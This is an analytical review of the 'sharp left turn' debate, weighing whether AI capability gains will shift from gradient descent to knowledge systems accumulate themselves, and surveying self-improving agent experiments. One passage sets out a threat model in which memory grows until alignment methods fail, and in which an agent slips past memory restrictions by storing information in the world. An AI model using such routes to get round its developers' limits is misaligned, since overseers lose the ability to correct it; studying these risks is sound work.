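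AI has since proved many such conjectures, but it is less clear whether it now accumulates knowledge in Byrnes's sense. Coding agents do a kind of accumulation when they keep notes from one session to the next and correct them. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes argues that notes are not enough. He imagines sealing a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks real geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights would not, however much text they could take in at once, because understanding a new field requires changing the weights.

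To show why, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks as input. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks. To produce each token, a model passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication first, and Byrnes doubts that one pass has enough layers to work through the whole chain of ideas. He also doesn't expect the model's own notes to help, because the next pass must make sense of them with the same weights. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week may be clear a month later.

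Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter on the essay replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, for example by comparing a new concept with familiar ones, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. Later passes would then start from a short account of the new idea instead of working it out again. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require many layers of new concepts, because existing fields supply most of what researchers need.

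The human case doesn't settle this dispute, because human culture has always accumulated in learners who could change. Textbooks let each generation start further ahead, but only because people study them, which changes their brains. If Byrnes is right, an AI could follow the human pattern only by updating its own weights as it works. Its gains would then come after its developers had finished training it, but they might still come from gradient descent, since Byrnes expects real continual learning to look like an algorithm that updates weights, possibly by that method.

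The Riemann proof may be relevant to Byrnes's view, which he had supported by noting that models had not yet produced useful new concepts. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the proof of the full hypothesis struck him at first glance as completely different. In the account that Zvi reproduces, Alpöge describes steering Claude towards a promising approach and then watching it far outpace him. But the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians have only begun to work out which of its ideas are new.

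### Outpacing the next training run

Human culture easily outpaced natural selection, which changes very little in a few centuries. Gains from an AI's stored knowledge have to compete with gains from training, and developers may release a better-trained model within months.

A toy calculation shows what this involves. Suppose training adds g points of ability a year. The system's stored knowledge contributes K points, and the system finds new knowledge in proportion to what it already has:

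dK/dt = rK

The system's own work becomes the larger source of new ability once rK exceeds g. With the invented values g = 10, r = 0.5 and a starting K of 1, this takes about six years.

| Year | Points per year from training | Points per year from the system's own work | Own work's share of new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 6 | 10 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 45.0 | 82% |

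This outcome depends on the system building on its earlier discoveries and on training not speeding up too much. If the system found new knowledge at a constant half a point a year, training would always stay ahead. If g grew at the same rate as K, the share from the system's own work would remain at 5%, however good the system became at learning by itself. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that g is growing. AI could therefore become very good at accumulating knowledge and still get most of its new ability from training. This never happened to humans because evolution did not speed up to match culture.

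### Ways the shift could begin

Also in 2022, a group of alignment researchers tried to make Soares's forecast more concrete by listing ways an AI's learning could move outside training. For example, a system might write documents to itself or search for better prompts for itself, and so improve faster than gradient descent could improve it. This is the closest of their suggestions to human culture, and today's note-keeping agents already do a modest version of it.

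They also suggested that training might produce a general method of learning, which would replace many narrow rules of thumb and make learning much faster. Gradient descent would have built the method, but the system would then use it to learn on its own. Soares's moon landing example assumes something like this, since rules of thumb for hunting and gathering would not have helped much with designing a rocket.

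A system's memory could also grow for a long time with little effect and then reach a critical point. Alignment methods would seem to work until that happened. Developers might restrict the memory to keep it from reaching that point, but a system can still pass information to itself by changing something in the world and later taking in the result. An agent that returns to code it wrote last week, for example, receives information this way even if it kept no notes.

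The remaining suggestion was that a new input might let a system use abilities it already had. For example, an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field might let a model do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. Or a model might learn how its own training and deployment work, and so plan more effectively. Its skills would have been improving steadily, but it could not have made full use of them without the missing input.

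This could produce the leap in ability that Soares predicts, but it wouldn't support his claim about where ability comes from, because training would have put the abilities into the weights and the input would only have brought them out. The freeze test could be misleading, because the whole gain would appear to come from the stored prompt. Researchers could guard against that by checking whether the gain depends on knowledge the system built up over time, or whether a few lines of advice would have had the same effect at the start.

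### A new source of ability without a sudden jump

The phrase "sharp left turn" suggests a sudden change, whereas the claim about gradient descent concerns where an AI's gains come from. Either could be true without the other. In the toy calculation, the system's own work overtakes training in year six, and nothing unusual happens that year. The main source of human progress also changed over a very long time. Conversely, developers could find a much better training method and produce a far more capable model in a single run. That jump would be sudden, but it would come entirely from gradient descent.

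Soares supports his claim about the source of gains by pointing to what people keep in their culture and textbooks. To support his claim about suddenness, he notes in his first 2022 post that humans sharply bent the curves for how fast and how high animals travel and how much they can carry. Those curves do bend sharply on the timescale of evolution. But aircraft appeared long after humans had begun to accumulate culture, so the bend doesn't show that the shift from genes to culture was abrupt.

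Byrnes accepts that the source of capability gains will change, but doesn't insist that capabilities will jump. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition from AI that cannot learn autonomously and without limit to AI that can, and he says this need not happen overnight. It might take only one training run with a better learning algorithm, but he would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years.

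Steady progress on benchmarks is evidence against a sudden jump, but it is compatible with a slow rise in the share of ability that systems work out for themselves. Researchers would have to measure that share directly to detect the rise. The speed of the change also matters because it affects how long developers have to find an alternative to gradient-based corrections.

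## Does the comparison between evolution and AI training hold?

Soares compares gradient descent to natural selection, and what an AI works out for itself to human culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human abilities grew explosively once culture took over from genes. But he argues that this happened because evolution wastes almost everything that animals learn, and that AI training has no comparable waste. His essay won first prize in the foundation Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI contest and drew several detailed replies.

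### Pope's argument

An animal's brain changes constantly as it learns where to find food and what to avoid, but that learning disappears when the animal dies. Its offspring inherit only genes, and the mix of genes in the species shifts slightly because some animals leave more descendants than others. So nearly all the learning happens in brains, but only the much slower genetic process passes anything on to later generations.

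Humans found a way around this. They pass on part of what they have learned, so each generation starts with better material to learn from. Pope estimates how much difference this made by supposing that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 20 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

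To recreate this situation, AI developers would have to train a model for billions of steps, make one small change to its design, delete everything it had learned and start again. In practice they spend most of their computation on training one large model, and every gradient step updates the weights that the finished model will use, so there isn't a huge amount of discarded learning for an AI to recover.

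Developers do train each new model from scratch, which looks wasteful. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is k, all the earlier models together used

1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + … = 1/(k − 1)

times as much as the new one. With k = 3, recovering all past training would add 50% to the new model's computation, and with k = 10 it would add 11%. In the human case, saving one part in 10,000 was enough to multiply the pace of progress by 100,000.

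### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

Pope's estimate is a product of four numbers:

R = u × T × f × q

Here u is the number of brain updates per second, T is the length of a generation in seconds, f is the share of learning that enters lasting culture, and q is the value of one brain update compared with one generation of natural selection. Pope in effect sets q to 1, but thinks it is probably higher.

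| Assumptions | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|
| Pope's | 126,000 |
| Generations last 30 years | 189,000 |
| The brain updates once every ten seconds | 6,300 |
| One part in a million enters the culture | 1,260 |
| A brain update is worth a thousandth of a generation of selection | 126 |
| The last three changes together | 0.06 |

No single change in the table reverses the result. If Pope's other numbers are right, culture outweighs genes unless the share passed on falls below about one part in 1.2 billion. The result depends mostly on f and q, because nobody has measured either and the estimates of both could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

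The estimate may also wrongly predict rapid cultural progress in chimpanzees, which learn tool use from one another. If even a millionth of what they learn entered a lasting culture, that culture should advance hundreds of times faster than their genes, and it does not. So f has to mean the share of learning that adds to what the previous generation knew. A young chimpanzee that learns nut-cracking from its mother learns a good deal, but the group knows no more than before. Pope's calculation shows how much a species could gain by accumulating knowledge, but it doesn't explain why only humans managed to do it.

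### Why other animals did not take off

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism. Animals have many ways to pass information to their young without genes, including imitation, chemical marks on DNA, inherited microbes and lasting changes to the landscape such as beaver dams. For example, a young leafcutter queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, according to ASU News. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Kulveit thinks these could support a great deal of copying. He argues that if animals had lacked only a way to pass on knowledge, evolution would have supplied one many times, and other species would have civilisations too.

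Pope answered that these channels were saturated, so they gave each generation the same advantage over what genes alone would provide.

A simple model shows how a channel can exist for millions of years without leading to progress. Suppose each generation discovers an amount L and passes on a share s of everything it knows. The inherited stock K then settles where K = s(K + L), which gives

K = sL/(1 − s)

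If half of all knowledge survives each generation, the stock levels off at L, the amount one generation discovers. At 90% it levels off at 9L, and at 99% at 99L. A modest improvement in copying can therefore produce a large increase in knowledge without a new channel. This supports Pope's answer, but the model assumes that every generation continues to make discoveries and can tell which ones are worth keeping.

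Kulveit was not persuaded. He thinks animals could have passed on more knowledge than they did, but that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. He suggests the decisive change may have been something like symbolic language, which lets existing channels carry much more information, as a modem does for an old telephone line. A species or an AI might discover a compact invention like that quite suddenly. His main point is that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule this out.

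Morgan and Feldman's review of animal culture gives some support to both men. Its evidence that other species also accumulate culture counts against an explanation based on transmission alone, but the constraints that eventually halt animal cultures fit Pope's answer. Morgan told ASU News that the constraint may be in how animals think, because they may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals, such as those involved in making breakfast. If so, the crucial difference between humans and other animals was in the learner's mind.

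### Is the human case still evidence about AI?

Pope concludes that if we know what caused the human takeoff, and AI development lacks that cause, then human evolution is no evidence about how fast AI will progress. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no reason to expect their own cars to explode.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected that the fast takeoff of human civilisation must be some evidence about AI. He argued that if civilisation had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely expect something different from AI.

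Bayes' rule can show how much. Let G be the claim that learning systems in general tend to take off as humans did, and let E be the human takeoff itself. Then

odds of G after seeing E = odds of G before × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

In a comment on Mowshowitz's reply, Pope puts P(E | not G) at about 1, because he thinks evolution's wastefulness would have produced the takeoff even if G were false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the human case is no evidence for G. But this assumes that his explanation is right. Suppose the explanation has probability c, and that a takeoff had only a 1% chance of happening if both the explanation and G are false. The human case then multiplies the odds of G by about 1.1 if c is 90%, 2 if c is 50%, and 9 if c is 10%.

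Nobody can be certain of Pope's explanation, so Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence. But it is weak evidence for anyone who finds the explanation at least as likely as not. The human record alone could justify much confidence about AI only if Kulveit's doubts were severe.

### How much learning does AI discard?

Pope thinks that for AI to take off the way humans did, an inner learner would need roughly billions of times the optimisation power of the outer process, and that nothing in AI research comes close. In model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. Developers also discard the small models they use to test training methods. But some of those OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's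 performance needed 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4, and Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much as the final training run.

Mowshowitz asks why the factor has to be in the billions. The inner process only has to be better at the relevant work. An AI's own learning would be the main source of new ability if it added twice as much each year as training did, even though nobody would see an explosion.

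Pope's comparison also leaves out what a model learns after its release. In Kulveit's example, a user explains something new to GPT-4, but the explanation is lost when the user opens a new chat. An animal's learning is similarly lost when it dies. Models probably lost little this way in 2023, because they did little sustained work between training runs, but they now do far more. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over the Navier–Stokes problem. At a few hundred tokens per message, that is around a billion tokens, comparable to Pope's figure for the number of brain updates in a human generation.

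The resemblance is loose, since writing a token doesn't change a model's weights the way an update changes a brain. Much of what the agents wrote was probably repetition or dead ends. Pope has also argued that a model learns about as well from gradient descent as from its input, to within a factor of ten. If so, keeping everything that agents learn would help a lot but would not multiply the pace of progress by 100,000. Developers can also train a later model on what the agents wrote, whereas natural selection could never copy the contents of a brain into genes.

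### How much does each step add?

Pope's estimate counts updates, but updates differ in how much information they add. Biologists have tried to measure this for natural selection in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In 1961 Motoo Kimura argued that selection can add at most about one bit to a species' genes per generation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit against the physicist David MacKay, who reached a different conclusion for species that reproduce sexually. Worden says no living species meets MacKay's assumptions about fitness, but accepts that both results depend on the choice of model. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) has since proved a general bound on the rate and found that selection adds information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many places in the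 genome.

Soares and Yudkowsky themselves agree that gradient descent is very different from natural selection. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, puts selection's limit at a handful of bits per generation. Everything selection adds must also fit into 3 billion DNA letters, or about 750 megabytes. Each gradient step adjusts billions of weights, so a thousand steps can teach a model much more than a thousand generations of selection can add to the genome.

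A large model can also hold far more than a genome. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, it could store about 180 gigabytes, more than 200 times the capacity of the human genome. This weakens the comparison, and so does the speed of training. Human culture overtook evolution, which added perhaps one bit every 20 years, but an AI's notes would have to overtake gradient descent, which adds information much faster.

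Reinforcement learning is more like evolution, because the model makes a long attempt and then receives a single score. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that if a model attempts a problem k times and each attempt is marked right or wrong, the scores contain at most k bits of information. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 7,500 school maths problems, going through the set three times with four attempts per problem. The scores contained at most

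7,500 × 3 × 4 = 90,000 bits

or about 11 kilobytes. That is tiny by the standards of pretraining, but still more than evolution would have managed. At one bit per generation, natural selection would have added about 15,000 bits in the 300,000 years since our species appeared.

Morris and colleagues then restricted training to just 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning still raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. When they trained it to imitate worked solutions instead, with the same 13 numbers, it reached only 83%. Nobody could fit a course in arithmetic into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of the relevant ability, and training made it use that ability more reliably. (The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining.)

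The result complicates both Pope's argument and Kulveit's. It shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of how much ability a step adds, which weakens any calculation like Pope's. It also shows that a very small change can release a lot of ability, as Kulveit suspects happened in human evolution. But in this experiment gradient descent made the change, and pretraining had almost certainly supplied the ability.

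### Do models already begin with human culture?

Early humans had to build their culture almost from nothing, whereas a language model learns from a huge amount of human writing before anyone uses it. This suggests that AI has already made its equivalent of the jump from genes to culture. A child also inherits a culture, but needs about 20 years to absorb a small part of it, far longer than pretraining takes.

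One commenter on Pope's essay drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that human writing may become far more useful once a learner understands enough to judge which parts are reliable and combine them. A model that reached this threshold would have several thousand years of recorded knowledge to draw on at once. It could then gain more from culture than early humans did, because they had little to inherit.

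There is evidence that models did not make full use of what they had read. In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people who remember many thoughts but cannot think new ones as deep as the deepest they remember. They offer this only as a guess, and add that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. Human researchers also leave much of the published data unused. Byrnes writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the data needed to answer a question is often already in published but poorly analysed papers. He says he sees this all the time in neuroscience.

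AI mathematics gives some idea of what happens when a learner gets better at using the store. Keating commented that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis drew on ideas people had already toyed with. Earlier models had access to those ideas too but could not turn them into a proof. Later models could, after better training and with more computation at run time. So part of the store did become useful only with a more capable learner, but progress came over several generations of models and largely through gradient descent. The commenter's threshold could still lie ahead, though developers who use existing models to select and improve training data should get some of the benefit before any model reaches it.

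The store of inherited knowledge is also finite. A model that made perfect use of everything people have written would gain a great deal once, and would then have to discover new things. Byrnes makes a version of this point against Pope. He agrees that language models resemble humans in how they inherit ideas, but says Pope leaves out how people select good ideas and keep building on them. Human progress continued after culture made up for the learning that evolution had wasted, and Byrnes expects the next 100,000 years to bring even more surprising changes than the last 100,000.

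### A sudden jump or a new source of ability?

Pope's argument about waste counts strongly against a sudden jump in AI capability like the one humans made. For hundreds of millions of years, what animals learned was lost when they died. Humans began passing a little of it on, and the effect was enormous because the loss had been so large. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, even if they could save everything their agents learn.

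The same argument is much weaker evidence about where new ability will come from, because an AI's own work could become a larger source of it than training without any sudden jump. In Pope's explanation of the human case, this can happen when a fast learner starts to keep its results while the process that built it remains slow. The main problem for Soares is that AI training is fast. Gradient descent adds far more at each step than natural selection did, and developers can run millions of steps in a year.

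Mowshowitz argues that AI will find its own ways of making progress that closely resemble culture. Pope accepts that AI systems might speed up progress by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data. Mowshowitz compares the research to people working out better ways to teach one another, and the search for data to people preparing lessons for their children. Pope sees little similarity in the case of research and a moderate amount in the search for data. Mowshowitz adds that each earlier stage of history was much shorter than the one before, from tens of thousands of years for early culture to centuries for industry, so a transition of a few years would continue the pattern.

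Even if Mowshowitz is right, his argument mostly supports expecting faster progress, not a move away from gradient descent, because better training methods still work through new weights. New data could add to knowledge outside training or become part of training. An agent that runs biology experiments and consults its files of results when planning the next ones has gained external knowledge, but if its developer trains the next model on those files, the gain becomes part of training.

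Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor counterpart to AI training, but he keeps part of Soares's comparison. He compares the human genome to the code that developers write, and a person's learning over a lifetime to the training run. In his illustration, a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, and then leaves them alone. She returns today to find cities, video games and contraception, although she never changed her design.

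This version doesn't depend on how wasteful evolution was, so Pope's calculation doesn't refute it. But the humans Ev describes keep learning through changes in their brains, so their success isn't direct evidence of how far a model could get with fixed weights.

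## How far can a model improve while its weights stay fixed?

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments that amount to the freeze test, letting notes, prompts or code build up around a model. Scores usually rise, often by a few percentage points and in one case from 10% to 99%. But most of the gains come early, and they depend on a reliable way to check which ideas worked.

### Lessons that a model writes for itself

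The most direct method is to let a model keep a page of notes. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, started with an empty page and gave the model a series of problems. For each problem xᵢ, the model writes an answer yᵢ with the current notes Mᵢ in its input. A second call to the same model then rewrites the notes:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

In the second step, the model has to judge its own answer without being told whether it was right, save whatever may help again, and correct or delete older notes. In another version, the software also looks up the three most similar earlier problems, and the model updates its notes before it answers.

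To find out how much the notes contributed, Suzgun and colleagues also ran the models with the same detailed instructions for solving problems and writing Python code, but kept the notes page empty. The last column below shows the better result from the two versions with notes.

| Model and test | Plain prompt | Instructions, empty page | Instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
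| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME maths 2020–24 | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o, AIME maths 2020–24 | 9.8% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graduate science questions | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, engineering questions | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote and saved a short Python program that tries every combination, then used it for almost every later puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and barely improved. GPT-4o could evidently write the program before it had any notes. The notes made it use the program consistently, and one line of advice from a person would probably have had the same effect. Gains like this can make the results of a freeze test misleading.

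Claude's results on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, look more like accumulation, but they need discounting too. Its score on the 2020–24 problems rose by 33.9 points, of which 23.4 came from instructions the researchers had written and 10.5 from the notes. The notes also increased run-time computation. On the 2024 exam, Claude used about 500 tokens per problem with the empty page and about 1,800 with the best-scoring version of the notes. But producing more answers didn't help. When Claude answered each question three times without notes and took the most common answer, it scored 33.3%, compared with 36.7% for a single answer and 50.0% with notes.

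*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a clean test of improvement with fixed weights, and its gains are smaller. Its agents store general strategies, including lessons from failed attempts. When a task arrives, the software finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the model's input. Afterwards, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes new lessons, which the software stores. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites such as shops and forums, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 57.4%. The agents took fewer steps than before, so longer work on each task doesn't explain the improvement.

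The largest gain of this kind on agent tasks came from keeping notes more carefully. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), splits the work into three roles, all played by the model DeepSeek-V3.1. One role attempts the task, another draws lessons from what happened, and the third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary software merges the entries into the existing notes, counts how often each one helped or harmed, and removes duplicates. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when the model could learn from correct answers, and to 57.2% when the only feedback came from running the task, such as whether the code worked. Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9% on the same test.

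### Prompts in competition with gradients

None of these experiments compares stored text with gradient descent on the same job. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, made that comparison. GEPA improves the written instructions that a model receives, and it borrows its method from biological evolution:

1. The software starts a pool with one simple prompt and sets aside some tasks for choosing between prompts.
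2. It picks a prompt from the pool. For each of the set-aside tasks it finds which prompts score best, and it drops any prompt that another one beats or equals throughout. It then picks prompt k with probability f(k)/Σf(j), where f(k) is the number of tasks on which k has the top score.
3. The model tries a small batch of other tasks with that prompt, and the software records its reasoning, its scores and any error messages.
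4. A model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins the pool, and the software scores it on the set-aside tasks.
6. When the budget runs out, the prompt with the best average wins.

Agrawal and colleagues ran this on Qwen3, a small open model with 8 billion weights, and also trained it by reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

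| Task | Starting score | Reinforcement learning | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Mixed maths problems | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |

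The evolved prompts beat reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks, using an average of about 3,900 attempts per task against 24,000. Pope's opponents could cite this result. Reinforcement learning gets only a score from each attempt, whereas a model that reads an error message can learn what to change. Writing lessons into the prompt can therefore be a faster way to adapt a model to a new kind of task.

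The result may not hold for leading developers, who train on far more than 24,000 attempts and across far more tasks. It may also depend on the task, since the gains were greatest where the model hadn't been told clearly what was required. For example, one evolved prompt explained that a second search should look for documents the first had missed. Changing the weights worked better on the hardest maths, where instructions can't easily supply the missing skill, although the difference was fewer than two problems on a 30-problem exam.

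### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A scaffold is code, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang and Hu of the ACE paper) presents a system that does this. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests each change instead.

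The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with an archive of one agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a command line and a file editor. In each round, the software chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The software then tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor agent sometimes leads to a good one later. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%.

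Part of that gain comes from extra computation at run time, since one of the changes was to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Another part may be luck, because the software selected the best agent by its score on the test tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent was also deliberately basic. The final one roughly matched the best open human-designed scaffold and fell short of the best closed ones, so much of what the software found may have been engineering that people already knew.

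Zhang and colleagues also put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both scaffolds.

| | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

New weights added nearly ten points with the evolved scaffold but made no difference with the bare one. Weights and scaffold combine here more like a product than a sum, as genes and culture do in humans. The scaffold accounts for most of the growth in this experiment, but the starting scaffold left most of the model's ability unused.

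Other researchers have since varied the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole lineage, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two of the original researchers, goes further. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent follows a fixed procedure, written by people, for finding improvements. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. With the models frozen, hyperagents improved at reviewing papers and designing reward functions for robots, and some developed a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The improved procedure still produced better agents when the researchers applied it to a different task, grading Olympiad mathematics.

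Of these systems, this one comes closest to Soares's picture, because it became better at improving without new weights. *Hyperagents* notes that the experiments used fixed sets of tasks and don't establish that such improvement accelerates or continues without limit.

### Search programs and shared findings

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve accumulates solutions to one problem at a time. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The software then takes some of the better programs found so far, and a language model proposes changes to them. The evaluator runs and scores each new program. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains, the scored program goes into a database that ranks programs by quality and variety and deletes some when it is full. The software takes programs from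 that database for the next round.

AlphaEvolve does all of this at run time, with the model's weights fixed. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with TTT-Discover, which adapts its weights to the problem while it searches. AlphaEvolve has produced new mathematical results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new proofs of how hard it is to approximate the best answer to the travelling salesman problem. But the database holds programs for only one problem. A user with a different problem has to start again with a new evaluator and a new seed program, and the model is no more capable than before.

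AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that settled nine Erdős problems with Lean, allows a rough test of whether sharing helps. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, the full version has many sub-agents that draw on one pool of proof sketches, while other agents rate the sketches for plausibility and novelty and rank them like chess players. A basic agent without the pool solved the same nine problems. So on these problems, the full version's pool and specially trained prover saved computation but produced no additional results. The researchers expect that saving to shrink as language models improve.

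### Advice that nobody has tested

Good external knowledge can improve a frozen model's performance a lot. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", folders of written instructions and scripts that an agent can open when it needs them, with 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points), where models had probably learned more of what they needed in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills outscored the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 without them.

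When the models had to write the skills themselves before starting, they did worse than with no skills. The loss was 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the agent confidently wrote a skill that was wrong. On an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) discusses, the average loss was only 1.3 points.

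These tests didn't allow for much learning. According to a comparison of benchmarks in *SkillFlow* (2026), SkillsBench doesn't test whether agents can revise skills or reuse them across a series of tasks. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found a similar lack of benefit from self-written skills in investment tasks, where the agent had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem. It suggests that such skills might still help if agents could test and correct them over many episodes.

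*Skill∞* (2026) supports that suggestion. On SkillsBench, its agent solved 45.5% of tasks with no skill, 42.9% with skills it wrote in one go and 56.4% with skills written by people. Automatically optimising a generic starting skill raised the agent's score to 60.7%. So the models of 2026 can produce better advice than human experts gave them, provided the system keeps improving it. A single draft supplies only one of Byrnes's ingredients, the ideas, and leaves out the selection.

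### The long mathematics runs of 2026

Research mathematics is a good place to test whether a model can use knowledge outside its weights to reach new results, because the model can't have recalled a correct proof of an open conjecture. On 6 November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't solve a problem with exponentially fewer looks at the input data than an ordinary computer needs, unless the problem has some special structure. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that PSI's system found a complete proof on the third day of its run and later improved it twice. The proof builds on published work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its key step is a new inequality that the system derived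 by pairing up strings of zeros and ones.

The system used a then-unreleased Anthropic model, which UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies as Fable 5.2. PSI's chief executive says the company builds memory systems for research, but neither account describes what the system stored during this run or mentions any change to the weights. An outside company with early access to a model can normally send it prompts but not retrain it, so the weights probably stayed fixed from the first day, when the system had no proof, to the third, when it had one.

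The improvements to the proof must have reused earlier work, since they started from a finished result. The first proof is harder to classify. It would count as accumulation only if the system built it from lemmas saved on earlier days, but it may instead have come from one of many independent attempts.

In another run, earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee without specialist mathematical training told a model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that the model worked for a day and a half, tried 650 ideas, directed 60 sub-agents and wrote 31 million tokens. That is about 48,000 tokens per idea and half a million per sub-agent. Each sub-agent has its own input, so one's discovery could help another only if the scaffold passed it along as text. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged over the Navier–Stokes problem must also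 have been passed along this way.

These runs therefore contain something like a culture, but it lasts a few days and is used for only one problem. To test whether the accumulated notes make the system more capable, a researcher could give the notes from a finished run to the same model, set it a different conjecture and compare its results with those of a copy working without the notes.

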